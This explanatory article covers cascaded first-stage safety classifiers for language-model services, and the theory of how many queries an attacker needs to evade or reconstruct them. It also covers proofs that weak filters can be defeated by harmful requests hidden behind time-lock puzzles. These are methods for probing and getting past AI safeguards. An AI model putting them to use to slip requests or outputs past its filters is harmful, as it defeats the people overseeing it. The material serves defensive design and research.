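# Cheap first-stage safety classifiers and how far attackers can probe them

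## How a cheap first classifier decides what gets checked

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a request to an AI service, or the reply the service is about to give, is harmful. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use these classifiers to catch people seeking help with weapons, cyberattacks or other misuse. Checking every request thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so many services first screen everything with a small, cheap model, called a first-stage classifier. A slower, more accurate second-stage classifier examines only what the first stage sends on. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reviews the published accounts of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds this pattern at all three.

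The drawback of this saving is that the weakest model in the system determines whether anything stronger is used to check a request. People who can observe its verdicts can send many requests and note which ones get through. The damage depends on how well the first stage withstands this probing and on what other checks follow it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier gives each input a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for inputs that look more harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags inputs that score above it and passes the rest. If every possible input were a point on a map, the decision boundary would be the line between the flagged and passed regions. The shape of that line comes from the training examples rather than from an engineer drawing it directly, and it may run through places where the developer had no examples.

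Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so an operator who wants to catch more harmful inputs has to flag more harmless ones too. In *SoK*, a survey of protective filters for language models, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the false positive rate to measure how much a filter inconveniences legitimate users.

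Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a first-stage classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10. It flags 95 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. If the service refused every flagged request, it would turn away a tenth of its legitimate traffic to stop 95 harmful requests.

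The service can avoid most of these wrongful refusals by sending flagged requests to a stronger check instead of refusing them. If this second-stage classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01 on the requests it receives, it flags about 86 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so wrongful refusals fall from 9,990 to 100. An operator can therefore tolerate a first stage that flags far too many requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for the two-stage system they built at Anthropic.

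### Series, parallel and routing

This arrangement, which puts the classifiers in series, is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such cascades to work by Viola and Jones in 2001. Web security also uses them. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) study pipelines in which a fast model closes most web requests as benign and escalates the rest to a slow examiner, which may be a language model or a person.

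Some cascades use two thresholds on the first-stage score. The first stage decides the clear cases at both ends and escalates only the uncertain middle. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes that middle range as a margin around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 escalates scores from 0 to 0.30, so fewer harmful inputs are missed, but the slower stage then takes up most of the running time.

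In a parallel arrangement both classifiers examine every request, and either can flag it.

Routing uses the classifier's verdict to choose which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router unrelated to safety, which picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model according to the type and difficulty of the conversation. A safety router chooses according to how suspicious the request looks. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answer requests that classifiers had flagged as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this fallback as a far better experience for the user than a refusal. Broad flagging is tolerable because users whose requests are wrongly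 flagged still get an answer, but a harmful request that the classifier misses goes to the strongest model on offer.

These arrangements can be combined. Two classifiers in series may produce the verdict that a router then acts on.

### Why a second stage cannot repair the first

Write r1 for the first stage's recall and r2 for the share of harmful requests, among those escalated, that the second stage flags. A series system catches a harmful request only if both stages flag it, so its overall recall R is

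R = r1 × r2 ≤ r1.

The inequality holds because r2 cannot exceed 1. The stages' errors don't have to be independent, because r2 is measured only on requests that reach the second stage.

With r1 = 0.95 and r2 = 0.90, the system catches about 86 of the 100 harmful requests in the example. If an attacker finds a way of wording requests that lowers r1 to 0.05 without changing r2, only five requests reach the second stage, which catches four or five of them. Even a perfect second stage would catch only five.

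A fall on that scale can happen without any probing. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained web-attack detectors on every type of attack but one, then tested them on the missing type, with thresholds set to escalate 5% of harmless traffic. One type was path traversal, in which a request gets a server to return files outside its public folders. ModernBERT, a small language model, escalated 99.8% of traversal attacks when trained on that type and 55.4% when not. For a simpler model based on short runs of characters, the figures were 97.3% and 2.1%. A second stage that checked only what this simpler model escalated could therefore have caught at most 2.1% of traversal attacks when the model had not trained on them. But Jev and Clef, two hosted commercial models that the team used without further training, escalated at least 97.6% of every attack type, although their undisclosed training data may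 have included these public attacks.

When two classifiers check every request in parallel, a harmful request escapes only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the miss rates multiply. With a recall of 0.95 for the cheap classifier and 0.90 for the other, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of harmful requests, or 0.5%. If an attacker lowers the cheap classifier's recall to 0.05, the pair misses 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and still catches about 90%. Even if the errors overlap completely, the pair's recall is at least as high as the better classifier's, whereas in series it can't exceed the first classifier's.

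The floor costs money because the expensive classifier has to run on everything. It also raises the number of false positives, since those from the two classifiers now add up instead of cancelling. An operator with a fixed tolerance for false alarms must therefore make each threshold stricter than it would be alone. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried rules that escalated a request when either of two models scored it high enough, with a single limit on how much harmless traffic the two thresholds could escalate together. These rules never escalated significantly more attacks than a single score did.

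Assuming that the two classifiers make mistakes independently is also generous. Classifiers that share training data or a parent model tend to misjudge the same inputs, and those are the inputs an attacker looks for when searching for wording that fools both. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of language models in penetration testing, models this overlap with ρ, the fraction of the first check's mistakes that the second check repeats. At ρ = 1, the second check adds no information. The paper describes two differently worded prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency".

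Developers try to keep their safeguards from making the same errors. OpenAI states in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models that it trains the model's own refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". Anthropic found in testing that a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, and an external classifier each caught things the other missed. This doesn't show that the safeguards' errors are independent, and neither company gives a number for how much they overlap.

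### What screening costs

If c1 is the cost of running the first stage on one request, c2 the cost of the second, and p the share of requests escalated, the average cost per request in series is

c1 + p × c2.

Running both classifiers on every input takes c1 + c2 compute, where c1 and c2 are the compute each stage uses per input. Cunningham and colleagues describe one version of their cascade in which the first stage uses about one-third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If c2 is 1, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 per input, less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for roughly 77% of the cascade's compute, which explains why developers work so hard to shrink it.

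The second stage can become the larger expense when it is a reasoning model or a human analyst. By the same formula, if the first stage escalates 5% of requests (p = 5%), this happens once a second-stage check costs more than 20 first-stage calls, a break-even point that Kisielewicz and colleagues report for Jev. An attacker can also raise p. Kisielewicz and colleagues made Clef escalate 97% of harmless requests by padding them with meaningless parameters, enough to overload the slower second stage.

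### When the first stage is a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. When two classifiers run in series, the first is a single point of failure for the pair, because the second checks only what the first flags. Whether it is also one for the whole service depends on the safety layers that run regardless of the first classifier's output.

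The main model's own refusals come first. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content. Refusal rates vary a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If 95 harmful requests slipped past the classifiers, as in the worked example, Astra would answer about 8 of them at those rates and Sol about 39. These numbers only give a sense of scale, because wording that deceives a classifier may make the main model more or less likely to comply.

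Output checks give a service another chance to catch harm, because a harmless-looking request can produce a plainly harmful reply. They count as a separate layer only if they run regardless of what the first stage decided. If the same first-stage classifier screens both the request and the reply, and a stronger classifier checks only what the first one flags, the ceiling r1 applies to the request and reply checks combined.

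Later review happens after the answer has been sent, so it cannot take the answer back, but it can lead to a banned account or a better classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude adds a short safety assessment to each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages treat the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so they do not account for harm that both missed. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

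Account enforcement acts on the person instead of the request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend an organisation's or a single user's access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. OpenAI defends relying on such layers by arguing that a would-be bioweapon maker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one answer that gets past one layer matters less than the refusals and bans that follow. This argument is reasonable for such projects, but it is weaker where a single answer is enough to cause harm. It is weaker still against a universal jailbreak, which is one strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a harmful domain.

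### What an attacker can observe

A query is one input sent to a system to see how it responds. Attackers use queries for two main purposes. Evasion means changing a harmful input until the classifier passes it while it still serves its purpose. Model extraction means building a copy of the classifier from its answers; the copy, or surrogate, lets the attacker practise in private. Both get easier the more each query reveals, and services differ in how much they reveal:

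- A score. OpenAI's free moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a numerical score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). With a score, an attacker can tell whether a small edit moved the input closer to the decision boundary, even when the verdict stayed the same.

- A label. Here the attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged the input, a situation known as label-only access. Anthropic's programming interface returns slightly more than a bare label: Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a refusal marker, usually the policy area concerned, and a short explanation.

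- A notice that another model has answered. It carries the same information as a label, since the fallback happens only after a flag.

- A change in answer quality. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports. A gap that small, between different sets of tasks, would be hard to detect from any single answer.

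- Nothing. A review that runs after the response need not leave any trace in it. OpenAI's account enforcement comes close for most organisations: an error appears only once access is already suspended, which does not tell the user which request caused it.

In a series system, an attacker who sees the final verdict can't always tell what the first stage decided, because a request gets an ordinary answer whether the first stage passed it or the second stage examined and cleared it. But if a router acts on the first stage's verdict alone, every response reveals that verdict.

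Anthropic has tried both visible and invisible safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a restriction on help with developing advanced AI models that weakened answers without telling the user. After an outcry, the company switched to a visible fallback. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that "[v]isible safeguards can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible safeguard could be narrower and ship sooner. Anthropic conceded that it had made the wrong tradeoff and that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them.

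After making the verdict visible, Anthropic began charging for certain refusals that arrive before any output. It says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

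## Theory: how many queries it takes to evade a classifier

Charging for refusals deters attackers only if they need many refused queries to evade the classifier. Researchers first worked out this number with spam filters in mind.

### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from errors. The adversary gains when a malicious message passes, but loses something for every feature it changes (a property of the message, such as whether it contains a particular word). It gives up when the changes would lose it more than it would gain from passing the filter. For example, a spammer has no use for an email that passes the filter but no longer sells anything.

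Their filter was naive Bayes, then the standard method for detecting spam. It scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If a spam email is 6 points over, the adversary needs the set of changes that removes at least 6 points with the least effort. If every added word takes the same effort, two words worth −3 each are better than three worth −2. When some changes take more effort than others, finding the best set is hard in general, but rounding the scores makes it quick.

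Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails. The filter missed 94 of the spam emails when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, which is now called a good-word attack. It missed 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

They then built a filter that accounts for disguised spam. For each incoming email, it estimates how likely it is that a spammer produced it by altering another message. This filter missed 93 spam emails when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms, with at most one false positive. That is a large improvement, but it depends on the filter's designer knowing which changes the spammer can make, how much effort each one takes and how the spammer chooses among them.

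When spammers and the filter took turns adapting, the filter's performance swung between two levels without settling. Words that spammers added to look innocent became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again.

### The cheapest message that passes

The adversary in this game knows every score in the filter, so it needs no queries. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead assumes an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses but not how it weighs them. This attacker can query any input but sees only the resulting label, and starts with one flagged and one unflagged example.

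The attacker also has an ideal message b, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and wants to send something as close to it as possible. If x is the altered message and both have n features, its cost is

cost(x) = a1|x1 − b1| + a2|x2 − b2| + … + an|xn − bn|.

Each weight a is the cost of changing one feature by one unit. For example, removing the product's name from an advertisement would have a higher weight than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier passes, and the attacker looks for an input with that cost.

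Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers ACRE learnable (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds such an input with a polynomial number of queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, measured by the number of features and the length of a full description of the classifier and the two starting examples. The family is ACRE k-learnable if the algorithm guarantees only a cost within k times the minimum.

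Not every family of classifiers qualifies. A classifier might pass only two of the possible combinations of n yes-or-no features. The attacker already has one of them. If they would prefer the other, they can find it only by luck or by trying a number of combinations that roughly doubles with each added feature.

### Finding the boundary by halving

Linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes, are far easier to attack. They flag an input when

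w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn > T,

where each w is a feature's weight and T is the threshold. If the features are continuous, so that they can take any value, the attacker can find the boundary with a line search.

Take a flagged point and an unflagged point 100 units apart, and query the point halfway between them. If the classifier flags it, there is a boundary crossing between the midpoint and the unflagged end; if not, there is one in the other half. Either way one query has cut the interval from 100 units to 50. Further queries cut it to 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, and after ten queries it is 100/1,024, or just under 0.1. In general, the number of queries is the logarithm to base 2 of the distance divided by the precision, rounded up:

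log2(100/0.1) = log2(1,000) ≈ 9.97, so 10 queries.

Ten more queries would make the answer about a thousand times as precise.

To recover the whole linear rule, Lowd and Meek's algorithm repeats this search across the features. It starts with the flagged example and changes one feature at a time to match the unflagged one, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. Finding it takes at most n queries. Multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdicts, so the attacker can set the size of this feature's weight to 1.

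A line search along that feature then finds a point just on the unflagged side of the boundary. Moving one unit further away gives a point whose total is about 1 below the threshold. The attacker then moves each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips. If the flip comes after 0.5 units, the feature's weight must be 2, because 2 × 0.5 makes up the missing 1; a flip after 4 units means a weight of 0.25. The attacker treats a feature as having no weight if even a very large move in either direction causes no flip.

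At about 10 queries per feature, plus up to one more per feature to find the starting point, a rule with 100 features takes around 1,100 queries and one with 1,000 features around 11,000. The total grows in proportion to the number of features. (An attacker who can see scores doesn't need to search at all, because a few equations give the weights.)

Once attackers know the weights, they need to change only the feature with the largest weight relative to the penalty for changing it, since changing any other feature would incur a larger penalty for the same reduction in the classifier's score. Because line searches are approximate, the total penalty may slightly exceed the minimum, but attackers can make the excess as small as they want with a few more queries. In Lowd and Meek's terms, linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any small ε.

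### When features are only present or absent

An email can't contain half a word, so a line search along a single word is impossible. For such yes-or-no (Boolean) features, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A feature with a tiny weight matters only when the other weights add up almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination can be very hard.

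The attacker can get around this because evasion doesn't require knowing every weight. If the attacker minds every change equally, they can always find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the spam email. They start from the legitimate email, treating it as the spam email with many changes made to it, and undo any change that isn't needed to pass the filter. They also replace two changes with a single new one wherever the message still passes, and stop when neither step works any more. If there were a passing message with fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful ones in the current message combined, so another replacement would still be possible.

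Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version on two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Their simulated spammer could change only words from a fixed list, and they ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

| Words the spammer could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
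| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

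More than half of the disguised emails were within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst was 50% above it. The table leaves out runs that failed at the start because no single word change flipped the verdict. These made up 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could rescue most of them by editing the subject line or starting from different emails.

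A polynomial number of queries can evidently be large. But most of the queries go towards reducing the number of added words, so a spammer willing to add 60 words instead of 30 could stop sooner. Lowd and Meek also designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they say that using knowledge of email would reduce the number of queries considerably.

### Convex regions

Most classifiers aren't linear. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to classifiers whose flagged or passed region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a crescent isn't. This family includes linear classifiers, whose regions are both convex, and anomaly detectors that pass whatever falls inside a sphere around normal behaviour and flag the rest.

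Suppose the flagged region is convex and cost is the weighted sum of changes that Lowd and Meek used. With two features, the points at a given cost C form a diamond around the attacker's ideal message. If the classifier flags all four corners, then by convexity it flags everything inside the diamond too, so any message that evades it must have a cost above C. If it passes a corner, the attacker has found a message that evades it at cost C. Four queries therefore show whether C is too low. With D features the diamond has 2D corners, and the attacker runs a line search on C, testing the corners at each value.

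For 100 features, this method takes at most 1,400 queries to get within 10% of the minimum cost, if the attacker starts with a thousandfold range known to contain the minimum. Seven rounds of halving that range on a logarithmic scale are enough, and each round tests at most 200 corners. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version for high precision, and prove that every method needs at least D queries in the worst case.

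If the passed region is the convex one, testing corners no longer works, because the smallest change that gets through may lie in the middle of a face of the diamond. Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method that samples points from the passed region and repeatedly cuts away parts that require too large a change. The number of queries grows roughly as D to the fifth power. This is polynomial, but for 100 features it means 10 billion queries before any constant factors, which is more emails than anyone would send to a spam filter.

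The number becomes exponential when the flagged region is convex and cost is ordinary straight-line distance. Points at equal cost then form a sphere, which has no corners. In many dimensions, even a large number of flagged points on a sphere leaves big gaps between them where a cheaper way through could be. To guarantee a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, any method needs at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

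queries in the worst case. With 100 features, getting within 10% takes at least 10^37 queries, while getting within a factor of two takes at least 1.3 million. If the attacker will accept slightly more than ten times the minimum cost, the corner method works again with a few hundred queries per round. So what is expensive is insisting on an almost perfect disguise, which few attackers need.

These results also apply to safety classifiers arranged in series or in parallel. In series, the system flags only the overlap of the two classifiers' flagged regions. The overlap of two convex regions is convex, so the corner method works on two linear classifiers in series just as it does on one. In parallel, the system passes only the overlap of the two passed regions, so the corner method is no longer guaranteed to work, and the only general guarantee is for the D-to-the-fifth method. An attack that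 needs fewer queries may well exist for two linear classifiers in parallel.

### Evading a boundary and reconstructing it

Evasion can take far fewer queries than reconstructing the boundary because it needs only one good input. After any number of queries, many different classifiers remain consistent with the answers. Reconstruction has to continue until these classifiers agree almost everywhere, but an evader can stop as soon as one low-cost input passes under all of them, even if they disagree elsewhere. For convex regions in general, reconstruction takes exponentially many queries, whereas Nelson and colleagues' evasion methods take polynomially many under the weighted-sum cost.

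An attacker who wants to evade a classifier repeatedly needs to know more of its boundary. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) studied an attacker who makes all the queries first and then has to fool the classifier without making any more. They asked how many queries this attacker needs to do at least half as much damage as someone who knows the classifier completely. The number depends on how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who knows the training method but not the training data.

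On a simple artificial task, Głuch and Urbanke compared a straight-line rule with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Two line searches find two points on the straight line, which are enough to determine all of it, however much data went into training. The shape of the nearest-neighbour boundary at each place depends only on the examples nearby, so the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Głuch and Urbanke suspect that neural networks are closer to the straight line in this respect, but they proved this kind of result only for artificial tasks. Their measure is also of little use for judging how many queries an attacker needs to get one particular message through.

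Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the number of queries needed to reconstruct a classifier depends strongly on what the attacker may ask and what the classifier returns. According to *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), an attacker who can only ask about examples from a given random pool needs roughly d/p queries to learn a linear rule with d features, where p is the share of examples in the rarer class. With 100 features and one example in a thousand flagged, that is about 100,000 queries, compared with about 1,100 for an attacker who can choose any point and already has a flagged example. Finding the first flagged example in the pool helps little with finding the next, because in many dimensions random examples have almost nothing in common.

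*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies classifiers that sometimes answer "review needed" instead of giving a verdict. If the classifier gives that answer at random, an attacker can need on the order of d/ε queries to reconstruct the boundary, where d measures the classifier's complexity and ε is the share of inputs that the attacker's copy may get wrong. If it gives that answer only near the boundary, the attacker needs on the order of d × log(1/ε) queries, because each such answer shows the attacker that the boundary is close. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the attacker needs about 10,000 queries in the first case and 660 in the second. This gap is a worst case, and it disappears for linear rules on well-behaved data.

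Gaikwad's experiments included four text-classification tasks. An attacker who saw the label and the nearest point on the other side of the boundary reached 98% agreement with the original classifier using 5 to 200 times fewer queries than one who saw only labels. That point reveals more than a "review needed" message would, so such a message would probably help an attacker less than these results suggest. Still, a cascade that escalates only uncertain scores also reveals information about the boundary if users can tell, perhaps from a delay, that a second check has taken place.

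A classifier can hinder attackers by withholding its answers in the uncertain zone near its decision boundary. In Gaikwad's simulations, the attacker already knew the boundary and wanted a confirmed pass close to it. The attacker always succeeded when the classifier withheld 30% of its answers at random, but never when it withheld the answers near the boundary.

The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on how many labels the classifier can return. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) studied attackers trying to identify which of H possible classifiers they were facing, where each classifier has a hidden trigger that produces a chosen label. They constructed two families of classifiers that return the same mix of labels to every query. Identifying the classifier takes on the order of log H queries in one family and on the order of H in the other, or about 20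 versus a million when there are a million candidates. The difference disappears if the reply reveals only whether the chosen label came back. An operator therefore can't judge how much a classifier reveals just from how varied its answers are.

### Requests written in ordinary language

The theory applies only partly to AI safety classifiers, because a neural network's boundary need not be convex. Points between flagged corners may therefore be unflagged, and the attacker is no longer guaranteed a near-optimal evasion. Line search still works, because any continuous path from a flagged point to an unflagged one crosses the boundary at least once. Repeated halving will find a crossing, though perhaps not the best one for the attacker. Irregular boundaries may not add many queries to reconstruction. On artificial irregular boundaries, Gaikwad found that the number of queries grew roughly as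 d/√ε, which for ε = 0.01 is 10 × d, compared with about 6.6 × d for a regular boundary.

A more serious obstacle is that attackers can't directly set the numbers the classifier works on. Many text classifiers first turn a request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then apply a linear rule to that list. The encoder in Gaikwad's experiments produces 384 numbers, so an attacker who could set each one freely could recover the rule with about 4,200 queries by Lowd and Meek's method. But there may be no sentence that corresponds to a given list of numbers, and finding one that comes close is hard. Nelson and colleagues make the same point about email. Gaikwad's attacker avoids this problem by using ordinary texts and the same encoder as the classifier, which works when the encoder is public. This approach is much harder against a probe inside a company's private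 model.

The cost function is also hard to apply to language model requests. Counting changed words is a reasonable measure for spam, where adding a few dozen irrelevant words at the bottom leaves the sales pitch intact. But adding the word "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase that changes every word may preserve it. Without a sensible measure of distance, "within 10% of the minimum cost" doesn't mean much. However, the attacker can use any wording that works, even if its cost is far from the minimum.

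Attackers have to meet a stricter standard of success than the theory assumes. A spam email succeeds once a person reads it, but a disguised request has to pass the classifier and then get a useful answer from the main model, which may refuse or misunderstand it. Even if many wordings pass, few may also get a useful answer. If a fraction q of attempts meet both conditions, and attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/q attempts on average, or 1,000 if one in a thousand works. For a particular request, q could be zero. None of the theorems gives its value, so it has to come from experiments.

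The theorems also assume that the classifier never changes and that nobody stops the attacker. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of today's filter would help against one retrained tomorrow. An operator who bans accounts after a few dozen flags could still miss a ten-query line search, but 100,000 queries would take thousands of accounts. Some attackers have that many, and Gaikwad cites Anthropic's announcement in February 2026 that three competing laboratories had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, in roughly 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

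## Theory: the limits of a filter weaker than the model it guards

An attacker can use thousands of accounts to learn where a classifier's boundary lies. A classifier weaker than the model it guards can also fail against someone who has never queried it, because the model may understand a request that the classifier can't. For example, a classifier that reads only English can't vet a request written in Welsh for a model that reads both languages. Training the classifier on Welsh would close that gap. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some gaps remain however well a developer trains the filter, if it does far less computation than the model it guards.

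### A request hidden behind a long calculation

Ball and colleagues assume a powerful language model that answers some harmful requests, and a prompt filter that passes or rejects each request before it reaches the model. The filter's developer can query the model but can't inspect its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The filter must pass nearly all prompts from a large and varied supply of harmless ones.

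The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device from 1996. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes p and q. The maker knows the primes, so instead of raising r to the power 2^t, the maker can take a shortcut and raise it to the remainder of 2^t after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

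With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver works through 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the solution is 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 40, gets a remainder of 24, and finds that 2^24 also leaves 16 after division by 55. For a larger t the solver has to do more squarings, while the maker's exponent stays below 40. (Real puzzles use enormous primes, because anyone can factor 55.)

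In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, and arranges the puzzle and the encrypted request so that together they look like random bits. A generator of harmless prompts normally uses random bits to choose each next word. The attacker gives it these bits instead, so the result reads like any other harmless prompt. The guarded model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could tell these prompts from harmless ones, it could also tell the puzzle from random bits, which the cryptographic assumption rules out.

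Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, set out the full statement. Take any model M that needs about t steps per token (a word or part of one), and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. Then there is an altered model M′, and a way of disguising harmful requests, such that:

- M′ answers a disguised request as M would answer the plain one.
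- M′ almost always answers harmless prompts exactly as M does.
- No filter that runs in far fewer than t^ε steps can tell disguised requests from harmless prompts with more than a slight advantage. Here ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the puzzle.

A filter in this position flags disguised requests about as often as harmless ones, so its recall on them is no better than its false positive rate. A first-stage classifier that escalates 10% of harmless traffic would escalate only about 10% of disguised requests.

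### How weak the filter has to be

The theorem doesn't support the conclusion that Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) draw in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. If t is 10^12 and ε is one half, t^ε is a million, so the statement in the lecture notes covers filters with far fewer than a millionth of the model's steps, but not a filter with a hundredth of them. The theorem also doesn't show that a filter as powerful as the model would work, since attackers might find inputs that fool that filter too.

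Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result in which more computing power doesn't help the filter, as long as it still runs in polynomial time. In practice, that includes any filter a company could run.

| What the filter reads | What the attacker and the model share | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No secret | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
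| Prompt | A secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All polynomial-time filters |
| Prompt | A public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
| Prompt and reply | No secret | Time-lock puzzles exist | All polynomial-time filters, even slower than the model |

Cryptographers widely believe these assumptions but haven't proved them. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle based on squaring, though newer puzzles may resist one.

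A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them has limits too. Some watermarks, which are hidden marks in generated text, survive limited editing, and Ball and colleagues show that a hidden request can survive the same edits.

The theorem for filters that read replies depends on an unusual notion of harm. The altered model hides something in its reply behind a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run, and the reply counts as harmful because of what the solution contains. Ball and colleagues think of this as harm that becomes clear only from its eventual effects in the world, as when a complex business plan subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't apply to weapon instructions written in plain language. Anyone who wants to use the hidden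 content also needs more computation than the filter has. A person can spend a week solving the puzzle while the filter must respond within a second, but a reviewer who reads the logs afterwards may also have that long.

### Judging what a program will do

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had earlier argued that filters face a limit that more computing power can't remove. Language models read and write programs, and by Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none does. For example, a program that runs some calculation and then deletes a file will delete it only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can tell for every calculation whether it will finish. So no filter can correctly tell for every program whether it deletes the file.

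Strictly, this applies only to programs with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible string of text, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can decide whether any given output is forbidden. Otherwise every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, because it could be a finite list of forbidden outputs, but there may be no general method for compiling the list. Even infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice, because for any mix of everyday outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and as small a share of the rest as the operator likes.

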